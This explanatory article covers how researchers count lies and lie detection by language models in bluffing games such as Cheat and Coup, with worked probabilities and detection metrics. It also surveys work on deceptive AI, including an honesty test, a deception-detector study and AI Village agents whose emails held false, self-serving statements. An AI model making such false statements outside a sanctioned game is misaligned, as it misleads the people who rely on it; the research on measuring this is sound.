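# Measuring Lying and Lie Detection by Language Models in Bluffing Card Games

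## How a bluffing game lets researchers count lies and accusations

In a bluffing game, players make claims about cards or dice that the other players cannot see, and those claims may be false. If another player challenges a claim, the hidden cards or dice are revealed and whoever was wrong takes a penalty. Cheat, Coup, Liar's Bar and Liar's dice all work roughly this way. Researchers have begun having large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play these games against one another or against simpler programs to learn how often a model lies and how well it detects other players' lies.

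Bluffing games suit the study of lying because a computer program deals the cards and tracks them. Researchers can check every claim against the cards actually on the table, so they can count lies instead of relying on opinion.

### The rules of Cheat

In Cheat, also called Bluff, BS or I Doubt It, players compete to be the first to get rid of their cards. Under the rules in Pagat's *Cheat / Bullshit / I Doubt It*, a page on a card-game reference site, the dealer deals a whole 52-card pack to between two and ten players. On each turn, a player puts one or more cards face down on a pile and calls out their rank. Turn order sets the rank: the first player calls aces, the next twos, and so on up to kings, then back to aces. The cards can be of any rank, so a player who has to call sevens may put down two sevens, or a four and a jack, but a player with no sevens is forced to lie.

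Any other player may then challenge, and the challenged player turns over the cards just played. If they are all of the rank called, the challenger picks up the whole pile. Otherwise, the challenged player picks it up. The winner is the first player to run out of cards and survive any challenge to that last play.

Lying helps players in this game even when nothing forces them to lie, because it gets rid of cards faster. Pagat describes a version from Fujian, China, in which players choose the rank themselves and could play a whole game honestly, but an honest player needs more turns to finish than a successful liar.

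Researchers usually simplify the game before giving it to a model. *Evaluating performance of large language models in bluff-based card games* (Şalk, 2025) used a 24-card deck, three players and a single rank for the whole game, and let only the next player challenge. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) used two players and gave them the option of putting down no cards.

### How a language model takes a turn

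A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs a program to describe the card game in words and turn its replies into moves. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source collection of text games, does this in a loop. The program determines whose turn it is and describes the game to that player. The model replies with text, and the program converts the reply into a move and updates the game. The loop repeats until a player wins.

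Merrill and Srivastava print an example of the prompt a model receives in their two-player version. The prompt gives the rules, then describes the last four turns in ordinary sentences, for instance that one player put down two cards and claimed they were threes, or that a player made a wrong challenge and picked up the pile. It then lists the model's own hand, the number of cards its opponent holds, the size of the pile and the rank the model has to call. In the example, the hand is two fours, a seven, a nine and an eleven, and the rank to call is five. The model answers in a fixed format, with the word "PLAY" and the positions in its hand of the cards it wants to put down. The other player's model then gets a similar description and answers either Challenge or Pass.

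The details vary between experiments. Şalk gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the rules, the game state, the players' past behaviour, summary figures such as win rates, and some strategy advice. The model could reason step by step before it moved, but it returned only the move.

In the two-player version, the game fixes the rank and the model only picks cards, so it can lie without writing a false sentence, for example by playing a nine when the rank is five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) counts gestures as statements where convention has given them a meaning. Playing a card under a rule that fixes what the act means seems close enough to such a gesture to count as a statement.

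Each player sees only part of the game, while the program has access to all of it. Merrill and Srivastava call these the participant's view and the oracle view. Their program marks a play as deceptive if at least one of the face-down cards does not match the claimed rank, whether or not the opponent challenges. Its log therefore includes unchallenged lies, which would go unrecorded in an ordinary card game.

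The log does not record why a model made a move, though. Guertler and colleagues warn that results depend partly on how well a model understands the rules and the format, and they mention reasoning models that sometimes reveal their cards during play. A model that confused a card's position with its rank could play the wrong card by accident, and the program would still mark the play as a lie.

### Four outcomes and five rates

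In these games, a lie is a claim that the player making it can see is false. In Cheat, players can usually see whether their own claims are false because they are holding the cards.

Every claim is either true or a lie, and the player who hears it either challenges it or lets it pass. That gives four possible outcomes. Suppose a player can challenge 100 claims, 40 of which are lies. The player challenges 20 of them and is right about 16.

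| | Challenged | Let pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Truth | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Four of the five rates can be calculated directly from this table. The fifth, the lie rate, requires a separate count of the player's own claims.

| Rate | How to work it out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of lies | lies ÷ all claims the player could have challenged | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
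| Catch rate | lies challenged ÷ all lies the player could have challenged | 16 ÷ 40 = 40% |
| Accusation precision | lies challenged ÷ all the player's challenges | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate | truths challenged ÷ all true claims the player could have challenged | 4 ÷ 60 ≈ 7% |
| Lie rate | the player's own lies ÷ the player's own claims | not in this table |

The base rate and the catch rate are both 40% here only by coincidence, since the base rate depends on how the opponents behave and the catch rate on how the player responds. In a two-player game where every claim can be challenged, the base rate one player faces equals the other player's lie rate. With three or more players, it is the average of the opponents' lie rates, weighted by how many claims each opponent makes.

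Catch rate and precision can differ widely. If the player in the example had challenged only once all game and happened to be right, its precision would be 100% and its catch rate 2.5%. If a player never challenges, its catch rate is zero and its precision is undefined, because precision is calculated by dividing by the number of challenges. The 80% precision in the table is impressive only because the base rate is 40%, which is about the precision a player would get by challenging at random.

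Without the log, researchers would have only what the players could see, which is the cards that challenges turned over. They would see 20 plays, 16 of them lies, and might conclude that the opponents lied 80% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. They could still calculate precision, which uses only the challenged claims, but the other three rates in the table need the 80 claims that nobody challenged.

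Which claims a player "could have challenged" also depends on the rules. Under Pagat's rules anyone may challenge, so in a four-player game each claim has three possible challengers, and once one of them challenges, the other two no longer can. It would be unfair to count those two as having missed a lie. Şalk's rule that only the next player may challenge avoids this problem, because each claim then has only one possible challenger. The 24 lies that went unchallenged in the example may not have been equally easy to catch, since the player's own cards may have made some of the claims impossible and others only unlikely.

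### Why researchers do not simply count lies in conversation

Outside a game, somebody has to judge whether a statement was a lie, which is difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no definition of lying is universally accepted. The traditional definition requires that the speaker believes the statement is false and intends the listener to believe it. A person who mistakenly believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and says so, has not lied. The judge therefore needs to know what the speaker believed, as well as the facts, and a language model's beliefs are hard to establish.

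Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give examples of how hard it can be to tell whether a model is lying. In one, from an honesty test called MASK, the model is told that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and that there has been an incident the President does not know about. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a short story. The test would mark this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. In another example, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They think the instruction had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it was wrong about its name but was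 not lying.

Researchers who study models in less controlled settings have the same problem. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* covers the AI Village, a project in which AI agents with their own computers pursue real-world goals. Over two weeks, several Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, and most of the emails contained false statements. Some were self-serving, and the models seemingly should have known better. The writers still declined to call them lies because they could not tell what the models intended.

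Even a game does not help researchers count lies much once the players can talk freely. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid exposure while the players discuss whom to suspect. In over a million tokens (word fragments) of discussion, the models mostly deceived by equivocating and told few outright lies. No program can check a vague answer against the state of the game, so a person or another model has to judge whether it was deceptive, and Merrill and Srivastava point out that human judgements of deception are known to be noisy.

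Cheat avoids most of these problems because players can say so little. A claim consists of a number and a rank, such as two sevens, so it can't be vague. Cheat also makes it easier to tell what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting statements that a model believes to be false, treats clear evidence in the text the model has just read as one ground for saying that the model believes something. In Cheat, the prompt lists the model's hand, which is very clear evidence of what cards it holds.

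Counting lies doesn't show whether a model intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues use a poker bluff as an example of tactical deception, which a player chooses because of its effect on someone else's mind. The poker player would act differently if they expected the opponent to react differently. They contrast this with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, and that may just have learned that whining works. A model that plays a wrong card whenever it lacks the right one, regardless of its opponent, looks more like the dog. It could have the same lie rate as a model that decides when to lie by watching its opponent. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change what the model knows about the opponent and see whether its play changes.

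### Lying within the rules

The rules of Cheat allow lying, so a lie in the game is not in itself misconduct, and a model that refused to lie would mostly just play badly. In Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, statements that a speaker puts forward in its own voice as true. A model does not break these norms when both sides know it is not expressing its own views, or when it plays a role or lies because the user asked it to. On that reading, a model that calls a jack a seven because researchers asked it to play Cheat has not violated the honesty norms.

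Some philosophers would deny that a model bluffing in a card game lies at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hugo Grotius, who held that nobody can lie to a person who has agreed to be told untruths. It also cites Thomas Carson, for whom a lie requires the speaker to vouch for the truth of the statement. Carson's example is two hardened negotiators who misstate their limits to each other and both know it. Card players are in much the same position. When researchers report a lie rate in a bluffing game, they use "lie" in a less demanding sense, to mean a claim the player could see was false.

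The rate of lying also depends on the rules. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents in a simulated sustainability game announce whether and whom they would attack on the next turn, then compared each announcement with what the agent did. Without permission to lie, the agents' announcements were false 44% of the time. Explicit permission raised the figure to 65%, mostly because agents more often named one target and then attacked another. A high lie rate in a game that invites lying is therefore poor evidence of how the same model would behave in a setting that doesn't. The 44% seems more worrying, but it is a looser count of lies than the one in Cheat, because it can include agents that changed their minds between turns. In Cheat, the cards are already on the pile when the player names them, so a change of mind can't be mistaken for a lie.

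## Cheat: impossible claims and unlikely claims

A catch rate counts all lies equally, though some are much harder to spot than others. In the earlier example of 100 claims, a player caught 16 of 40 lies. Suppose 10 of those lies were impossible claims, which the player could have ruled out by counting cards, and the other 30 were false but possible. One player might catch all 10 impossible claims and 6 of the others. Another might catch 1 of the 10 and 15 of the 30. Both have a catch rate of 40%, but the first counts cards reliably and rarely challenges claims that could be true, while the second often challenges such claims and overlooks cards in its own hand.

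Researchers have to score provable lies and improbable claims separately to see this difference. A provable lie is a claim that another player can be certain is false, given what they have seen. An improbable claim is unlikely given what another player has seen, but it could be true.

### Counting the kings

Suppose four players have 13 cards each from a 52-card pack, and an opponent opens the game by putting down two cards and calling "two kings". A player who holds three of the four kings knows that at most one is left for everybody else, so the claim is provably a lie. The same counting applies to any other rank.

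A player with fewer kings can't rule the claim out, but can work out how likely the opponent is to hold at least two. Of the 39 cards this player can't see, 13 are in the opponent's hand and 26 are in the other two. Each missing king is equally likely to be any of the 39.

If the player holds two kings, the other two could be in 741 pairs of places (39 × 38 ÷ 2). In 78 of those pairs (13 × 12 ÷ 2), both places are in the opponent's hand, so the chance that the opponent has both kings is 78 ÷ 741, or 10.5%.

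If the player holds one king, the other three can be placed in 9,139 ways. The opponent has exactly two of them in 78 × 26 = 2,028 of those ways, because the third king can be in any of the 26 other places, and has all three in 286. The opponent therefore has at least two kings in 2,314 of the 9,139 ways, or 25%.

If the player holds no kings, there are 82,251 ways to place the four missing ones. The opponent has exactly two in 25,350 of them, three in 7,436 and four in 715, a total of 33,501, or 41%. So even a player with no kings should think, before hearing the claim, that the opponent probably has fewer than two.

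Players have reason to suspect a claim much more often than they can prove it false. To rule out "two kings", a player needs three or four kings, which happens in only about 4% of deals. Larger claims are easier to disprove because it takes fewer kings to contradict them. A player can rule out "three kings" in 26% of deals and "four kings" in 70%. Only a player with all four kings can rule out "one king", and that happens in 0.3% of deals.

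A careful liar would therefore lie about one card at a time. In *Combining Prediction of Human Decisions with ISMCTS in Imperfect Information Games*, Bitan and Kraus (2017) had 60 people play a two-player version of Cheat against one another. About 60% of the claims in those games were for a single card.

### What counts as proof

At the start, players can judge claims only by the cards in their hands. Later they can also use the cards they have laid on the pile. A player who has put down two kings and still holds a third can rule out anyone else's claim of two kings, as long as nobody has picked up the pile since. Challenges reveal some cards to everyone. A player who picks up the pile sees every card in it and learns which earlier claims were lies, though too late to challenge them.

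Under Pagat's rules, a challenge reveals only the cards just played, but in Bitan and Kraus's version it reveals the whole pile, so everyone can see which cards the loser takes. The program Bitan and Kraus built to play against people tracked those cards to estimate its opponent's hand.

This kind of tracking can show that a claim is plausible as well as that one is impossible. Suppose a player holds one king and sees two others go into Anna's hand after a challenge. If Anna later calls two kings, she may well be telling the truth. If Ben calls two kings while Anna still has hers, he must be lying, because he can have at most one.

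Whether a lie is provable depends on who hears it. Suppose an opponent with one king calls two, and the three other players hold three kings, none and none. The player with three kings can prove the lie, while the other two would each estimate a 41% chance that the opponent has the cards. To sort lies into provable and unprovable, a program has to work out what each possible challenger has seen. In the terms Merrill and Srivastava use for their two-player game, the program needs the oracle view to determine whether the claim was false, and the participant's view to determine whether that participant could have known.

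It also depends on memory. Merrill and Srivastava's prompt describes only the last four turns. If a challenge exposed a king six turns ago, a person at the table could remember it, but a model given only that prompt could not. Researchers have to decide whether "has seen" covers everything since the deal or only what is in the prompt. Under the first definition, they would blame the model for missing a lie it could not detect from the prompt.

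Claims can also contradict one another. If three players have called two kings, two kings and one king, and nobody has picked up the pile in between, they have claimed five kings from a pack that has four, so somebody lied. The total does not show who, and the players can only challenge the latest claim, which may be true. With two players, the listener may know who lied. A player who has held two kings since the deal, and has heard the opponent call two kings twice on the same pile, knows that at least one of those claims was false. But the false one may have been the first, so the second is improbable but not provably a lie.

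Such contradictions must be common in the simplified game that Şalk used. Everyone has to call the same rank, which only six of the 24 cards match, and each player starts with eight cards, so nobody can get rid of a whole hand without lying. Once the claims on a pile add up to more than six cards, every player knows that at least one claim is a lie.

### How the number of players changes the catch rate

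When two players split the whole pack, each holds 26 cards and so knows exactly which 26 the opponent holds at the start. A player with three kings, for example, knows that the opponent has one. Either player can therefore check every opening claim against the opponent's hand.

Having only two players isn't enough, though, if many cards are left undealt. In Bitan and Kraus's version, each player gets eight cards and the rest stay in a deck, so a player can't see most of the pack. The table gives the chance that an opponent holds at least two kings under each of the three arrangements.

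| Kings in the listener's own hand | Two players, 26 cards each | Four players, 13 cards each | Two players, 8 cards each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41% | 15% |
| One | 100% | 25% | 8% |
| Two | 100% | 10.5% | 3% |
| Three or four | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the opponent has fewer than two kings, an opening call of "two kings" must be a lie. With two players and the whole pack dealt, the listener can always prove it. With four players, any one listener can prove it in about 6% of these deals. Only one of the three listeners can hold three or more kings, so the chance that one of them can prove the lie is about 18%. With eight cards each and the rest left in a deck, the listener can prove it in about 1% of these deals.

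The same catch rate can therefore reflect different play depending on the number of players. A model that catches half of these lies in the first game has missed the other half even though its own cards ruled them out. With four players, catching half requires either judging opponents well or challenging often. If a player challenged only what it could prove, its catch rate on these lies would fall from 100% to 6% when two more players joined, with no change in skill.

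Even a player who knows the opponent's whole hand can't always tell whether a claim in Cheat is true. The claim is about the cards put down, and an opponent who has two kings may claim to play them but put down a four and a jack. In the two-player game with the whole pack, a player can therefore prove that an opening claim is a lie exactly when the opponent doesn't hold the cards claimed. After the opening, the player still knows which 26 cards the opponent started with, but not which of them are already on the pile.

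### Why an unlikely claim need not be a lie

A player who holds two kings knows that an opponent had only a 10.5% chance of getting the other two. If the opponent then calls two kings, that chance goes up, because players who have two kings are more likely to call two kings than players who don't. The chance that the opponent is lying is therefore not simply the remaining 89.5%.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, takes this into account. Let h be the chance that the opponent holds the cards, a the chance that an opponent who holds them makes the claim, and b the chance that an opponent who does not hold them makes it anyway. Then

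chance of a lie = (1 − h)b ÷ (ha + (1 − h)b)

Suppose h is 0.105, a is 0.9 and b is 0.2. In 1,000 such deals, the opponent has the two kings in 105 and calls them in about 95 of those. In the other 895, the opponent falsely calls two kings 179 times. That makes about 274 claims of two kings, of which 179, or 65%, are lies. A player who challenged every such claim would still be wrong about a third of the time.

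The formula assumes that an opponent who has the kings and calls them also plays them. If opponents sometimes hold the kings back, the chance of a lie is somewhat higher.

The chance of a lie depends heavily on b, which measures how readily the opponent bluffs. This table gives that chance in the four-player game for three values of b, with a fixed at 0.9.

| Kings in the listener's own hand | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 |
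|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 24% | 45% |
| One | 14% | 40% | 62% |
| Two | 32% | 65% | 83% |
| Three or four | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A player holding the same two kings should mostly believe a cautious opponent and mostly disbelieve a reckless one. The answer of 89.5% is right only if a and b are equal, which would mean that the opponent's claims don't depend on their cards. The bottom row is the same for every opponent because an impossible claim is always false.

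The values of a and b depend partly on the rules. Under Pagat's rules, the opening player in a four-player game has no card of the required rank in 30% of deals and must lie. Merrill and Srivastava's players can put down no cards instead, and Bitan and Kraus's can draw one from the deck. Both rules let a player without the right cards avoid lying, which should lower b.

The same calculation is simpler in Coup, where players claim to hold particular role cards, because a player who has the card is telling the truth. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) describes a program that advises Coup players when to challenge. The deck has 15 cards, three for each of five roles, and each player starts with two, so the chance of having a given role is 37%. Huynh assumes that players claim a role about 85% of the time when they have the card and 15% of the time when they don't. With those figures, the formula gives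 a 23% chance that a claim is a lie, even though the player probably wasn't dealt the card.

Huynh's program handles impossible claims separately. If all three cards of a role are already face up, nobody can truthfully claim it, and the program advises a challenge. For any other claim, it estimates the probability that the claim is true. In testing, it multiplied this estimate again with each new piece of evidence and set no lower limit, so it gave some true claims a probability of about 10⁻³⁴. Of 2,670 challenged claims, it had wrongly advised a challenge on 942 and wrongly advised against a challenge on 96.

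b can also change during a game. Imran had language models play Coup and noticed that Claude Opus was more likely to pretend to have a card when another player threatened it, for example by trying to steal its coins, even when the odds were poor. An opponent who knew this should have trusted Opus less when it was under threat.

In Bitan and Kraus's first experiment, 60 people made 1,275 true claims and 1,157 false ones. The researchers trained a program to tell the two apart using 21 features of each player's behaviour and the state of the game. The most useful features included how long the player took to move, how often they had been caught relative to how often they had lied, and how often they had drawn from the deck. The program correctly classified about three quarters of both the true and the false claims. Very few opening lies are provable with eight-card hands, so most of this success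 probably came from the players' behaviour. A language model that reads a written description of the game usually isn't told how long an opponent took to move, but it could use the opponent's record of getting caught.

In a second experiment, 120 people each played against one of three versions of Bitan and Kraus's game-playing program. The first version treated every claim as equally likely to be true or false, the second used the trained predictor, and the third secretly looked at the cards but was limited to judging claims correctly 85% of the time. The better the program judged claims, the more games it won. People also seemed to lie less against the better judges. Of their claims, 44.8% were false against the first version, 42.4% against the second and 40.4% against the third, but these differences were not statistically significant. If they are real, b depends on the challenger as well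 as the liar.

Huynh's rule is to challenge a claim when the chance of a lie times the gain from catching it exceeds the chance of the truth times the loss from a wrong challenge. In two-player Cheat, the gain and the loss are about equal because one player or the other picks up the same pile, so the chance of a lie only has to exceed 50%. With four players, a wrong challenger takes the whole pile, while a right one hands it to only one of three rivals. If the gain to the challenger is then a third of the loss, the chance of a lie has to exceed 75%. A player who let the 65% claim pass would then be making a good decision, even if the claim turned out to be a lie. Letting a provable lie pass is much harder to excuse, because challenging it cannot fail.

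### What each kind of lie tests

To catch a provable lie, a model has to notice the kings in its own hand, remember the ones it has seen elsewhere, add them up and compare the total with the claim. It doesn't need to reason about its opponent. To judge an improbable claim, it has to use probability to estimate h and an understanding of its opponent to estimate a and b.

A language model can have one ability without the other. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI models in a small version of Liar's Poker, a game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hands. The models worked out probabilities for the digits they couldn't see, but generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. In the formula, that assumption sets b to zero, which makes the chance of a lie zero for every claim that could be true. A model that played Cheat this way might catch every provable lie but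 never suspect any other lie.

Few researchers report impossible and unlikely claims separately, and none who have tested language models in Cheat seem to. Şalk measured how often bluffs and challenges succeeded. Merrill and Srivastava labelled each play as deceptive or not. Huynh's program treats impossible claims differently, but Huynh sorted its errors by action, such as stealing coins, and not by whether the claim was impossible.

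Separating impossible claims from unlikely ones would take little extra work. For each claim, the game program can count the cards of that rank that a potential challenger knows the claimant cannot have played. If that count plus the number claimed is more than four, the claim is impossible. Researchers could then report how often a model catches provable lies, along with its false-alarm rate, since a model that challenges every claim would catch them all. For unlikely claims, they could check whether the model challenges "two kings" more often when it holds two kings than when it holds none. They could also keep the cards the same and vary how often the opponent bluffs, which is easiest with scripted opponents.

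Researchers could also ask the model what it believes. A model that lets an impossible claim pass may have miscounted, or it may have counted correctly and failed to act on the result. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes such a prompt for a poker game with 20 numbered cards. The prompt describes the betting so far and asks only which card a particular opponent most likely holds. A similar prompt in Cheat could ask how many kings the opponent might have.

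Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, come closest to the separation between impossible and unlikely claims that Cheat needs, although Cheat was not one of their five games. They tested three fairly small open-weight models, of 12 to 14 billion parameters, on games that included poker variants and Liar's Dice with one die each. At every decision they asked for a move and then, in a separate query, for the model's probabilities for what the opponent was hiding. They measured how far these were from the correct probabilities and, separately, how much probability the models gave to possibilities that the correct answer ruled out. The second measure is similar to checking whether a Cheat player thinks the deck could contain a fifth king.

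Without memory of earlier play, the models would have had to shift 25% to 29% of their stated probability to match the correct answer. Their moves also fitted their stated beliefs poorly. They chose a best move for those beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance. A model could therefore miss a provable lie even if it gave the right answer when asked about the cards. Kingston and colleagues interpret this mismatch cautiously, because the two queries described the opponent differently and the model may have acted on a belief it did not state.

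Kingston and colleagues' measure would also need to change before researchers could use it to identify provable lies. They calculate the correct probabilities for an opponent who plays a near-optimal strategy. Such an opponent might never make a certain move with a certain hand, so their method can rule out a hand that is possible given the cards. In Cheat, a foolish claim may still be true, and it is a provable lie only if it is impossible given the cards.

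## Coup: telling detection from challenging everything

Coup has 15 role cards, three each of Duke, Assassin, Captain, Ambassador and Contessa. Each player starts with two coins and two face-down cards, and the last player with a face-down card wins.

Each role gives its holder certain powers. A Duke can take three coins from the bank, a Captain can steal two from another player, and a Contessa can block an assassination. Players may claim any role, whether or not they have the card, and the move goes ahead unless someone challenges. A challenged player has to show the card. Whoever is wrong loses a card, which stays face up for the rest of the game. A player who shows the claimed card shuffles it back into the deck and draws a new one.

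Coup's rules never force a player to lie, because anyone can take one coin without claiming a role. *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) uses Coup for its experiments on lying partly because lies are unambiguous in it, unlike in poker. An early challenge is always a gamble, though, because a player who has seen only two cards can't rule out a claim to a role that has three copies.

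### Imran's experiment

Saba Imran ran 53 games of Coup, each played by the same six models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before every decision, the program gave the model the rules, its own cards, everyone's coins and a log of past moves. The model replied with a move and its reasoning. The program saved the reasoning but never showed it to the other models or to the same model on later turns. In some games, the models could also post a public message with each move, for example to back up a bluff or taunt an opponent.

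All six models bluffed. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro faced an assassination and had no Contessa to block it. It claimed to have one anyway, reasoning that a challenge was unlikely because the attacker had only one card left and a wrong challenge would knock the attacker out.

Sonnet seemed most inclined to bluff, while the GPT-5 and Gemini models got away with bluffing more often than the Claude models. Opus never got away with a bluff in the games with discussion. The GPT-5 models did best overall, but there were upsets. Without discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to do better than GPT-5 mini. Imran suspects that Coup is too easy for these models, which would mean that many of the games were decided by luck.

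Imran counts a bluff as successful if nobody challenges it. The success rate therefore depends on up to five opponents, so it is a poor measure of how well any one of them detects lies. If each of five opponents independently had a 13% chance of challenging a bluff, about half of all bluffs would succeed.

### Did discussion help the liars?

Models were 7.4% more likely to get away with a bluff when discussion was off, and failed bluffs were far more common when it was on. Both findings suggest that discussion made bluffs riskier. Imran also concludes from the failed bluffs that play was more honest with discussion, but this doesn't follow. A failed bluff is a lie that somebody challenged, so an increase could come from more lying or more challenging, and neither would make play more honest.

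Imran adds that with discussion, players were far more likely to be eliminated by coups and assassinations than by misjudging hidden cards. That is odd if failed bluffs had become much more common. It would make more sense if Imran had meant that failed bluffs were *less* common, but that is hard to reconcile with the 7.4%.

Imran's account also has smaller inconsistencies. Imran writes that the models did not bluff less, and soon afterwards that trends in bluffing frequency were mixed. Games lasted one or two rounds longer with discussion. Imran first takes this as a sign that discussion made players less aggressive, but later suggests that players were more cautious without discussion. It is also unclear whether the 7.4% increase is relative or in percentage points.

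This study therefore leaves it unclear whether discussion helps liars. Khoj, which hosts the project, links to the full game logs and analysis scripts, so other researchers could recount the bluffs.

### Why winning challenges may not show detection

Imran's "challenge win rate" is the same as accusation precision. GPT-5 stood out on this measure, but Imran found fairly good rates for all the models and took them as a sign that the models weigh risk well. Yet wrong challenges were also the most common reason players were eliminated. Imran also notes that the win rate ignores how readily a model challenges. An aggressive player may challenge often, even with little confidence.

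To see how much this matters, suppose a player challenges at random. Let p be the base rate of lies and q the share of claims the player challenges. Out of N claims, the player challenges qpN lies and q(1 − p)N true claims, so

precision = qpN ÷ (qpN + q(1 − p)N) = p

A player who challenges claims at random has an expected precision equal to the base rate of lies, whether it challenges one claim in ten or every claim. If 60% of claims are lies, a player with no ability to detect them will still win 60% of its challenges on average.

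This problem also arises in other kinds of classification. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) notes that a classifier that labels everything positive has a precision equal to the share of positives. *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) extends the point to recall, which is the catch rate in these games. When a classifier performs at chance level, its precision depends only on how common positives are, and its recall depends only on how often it labels cases positive.

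Players who can detect lies have the same problem. Suppose a player catches 60% of lies and wrongly challenges 20% of true claims. Among 1,000 claims of which half are lies, it challenges 300 lies and 100 true claims, so its precision is 75%. If only a tenth are lies, it challenges 60 lies and 180 true claims, and its precision falls to 25%. The player is equally good at telling lies from truths in both cases. In general, with catch rate c and false-alarm rate f,

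precision = pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f)

A precision of 25% can therefore be better evidence of detection than a precision of 50%. The 25% is two and a half times what random challenging would achieve if a tenth of claims are lies, while the 50% is no better than random if half of them are.

The frequency of bluffing in Coup varies widely. *Player Psychology and Decision-Making in the Card Game COUP* (Yang, Shi and Han, 2026) reports on eight games among ten people who had never played before. The players bluffed only 34 times, and for every type of action, fewer than 30% of attempts were bluffs. Keane and colleagues trained programs, which were not language models, to play Coup and then changed how much weight the programs gave to lying. When lying earned a reward, up to 70% of one program's actions were lies, and when lying carried a penalty, the share fell to near zero.

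The base rate can differ between players at the same table, because no player faces its own claims. Suppose Sonnet lies in half of its claims, the other five models lie in a fifth of theirs, and all six make equally many claims. Sonnet then faces a base rate of 20%, while each of the others faces 26%. If all six challenged at random, Sonnet would appear to be the worst at detecting lies only because it lied the most.

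A program's score for challenging bluffs can depend heavily on its opponents. Huynh tested CoupVisor, the program that advises Coup players when to challenge, in 250 simulated games against mostly aggressive scripted opponents and 250 against mostly honest ones. Its F1 score, an average of precision and catch rate that is pulled towards the lower of the two, was 0.56 against the aggressive opponents and 0.28 against the honest ones.

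### Better measures of detection

The simplest remedy is to report precision together with the catch rate and the base rate of lies. Readers can then compare precision with what random challenging would achieve, and see whether a player got high precision by hardly ever challenging.

Researchers can combine the two rates into one score by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate. A random challenger scores zero whatever the base rate, because it challenges lies and truths at the same rate. The player who catches 60% of lies and challenges 20% of truths scores 40 points in both cases above. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure, called Youden's J, for choosing between programs that label AI models' output. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls it informedness and warns that a system that scores worse on it can look better on precision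 or recall.

J still depends on how readily a player challenges. Signal-detection theory, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models' decisions about when to act, tries to separate that readiness from the ability to detect. It assumes that each claim arouses some amount of suspicion, that lies arouse more on average, and that the player challenges whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for lies and for truths, in standard deviations:

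d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For the same player, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.1. The first three players in this table have that sensitivity and differ only in where they set the threshold.

| Player | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if half of claims are lies | Precision if a tenth are lies | J, in points |
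|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 17% | 2% | 89% | 49% | 15 |
| Moderate | 60% | 20% | 75% | 25% | 40 |
| Eager | 80% | 40% | 67% | 18% | 40 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| Challenges everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% | 0 |

When lies are rare, the cautious player has almost twice the precision of the moderate one but is no better at telling lies from truths. A model could therefore rank first by challenge win rate just by being cautious.

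Prompts can also shift the threshold. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), language models read different theories of deception and then judged whether messages were truthful. Models given truth-default theory, which holds that people normally presume others are honest, generally became more likely to call messages truthful, whether or not they were. If a new prompt made a Coup player challenge more often and catch more lies, researchers would need to check the player's false alarms before concluding that it had become better at detecting lies.

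The formula for d′ assumes two bell curves of equal width, and it can't be used if either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. J can still be calculated at those rates, so it is more practical for small samples.

Neither measure shows who plays best. Collot and colleagues compare a cautious judge, which had perfect precision but caught only 20% of violations, with one that caught 25% but had a 2.5% false-alarm rate. The second judge scores higher on J, by 22.5 points to 20. A Coup player might still prefer to judge like the first, since a player loses a card for each false alarm. How much a player should risk depends on the game's rewards and penalties.

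The cautious judge resembles a player who challenges only provable lies and so has perfect precision without ever judging an opponent. If a fifth of the lies were provable, the player would have a catch rate of 20% and a J of 20 points. Scoring the provable lies separately would reveal this strategy, because the player's catch rate and J would be zero on all other claims.

### How many challenges are enough

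A player who wins 16 of 20 challenges has a precision of 80%, but 20 challenges are too few for a reliable estimate. The usual textbook formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 98%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such intervals are usually too narrow for small samples. If a player wins five challenges out of five, the formula fails completely and gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

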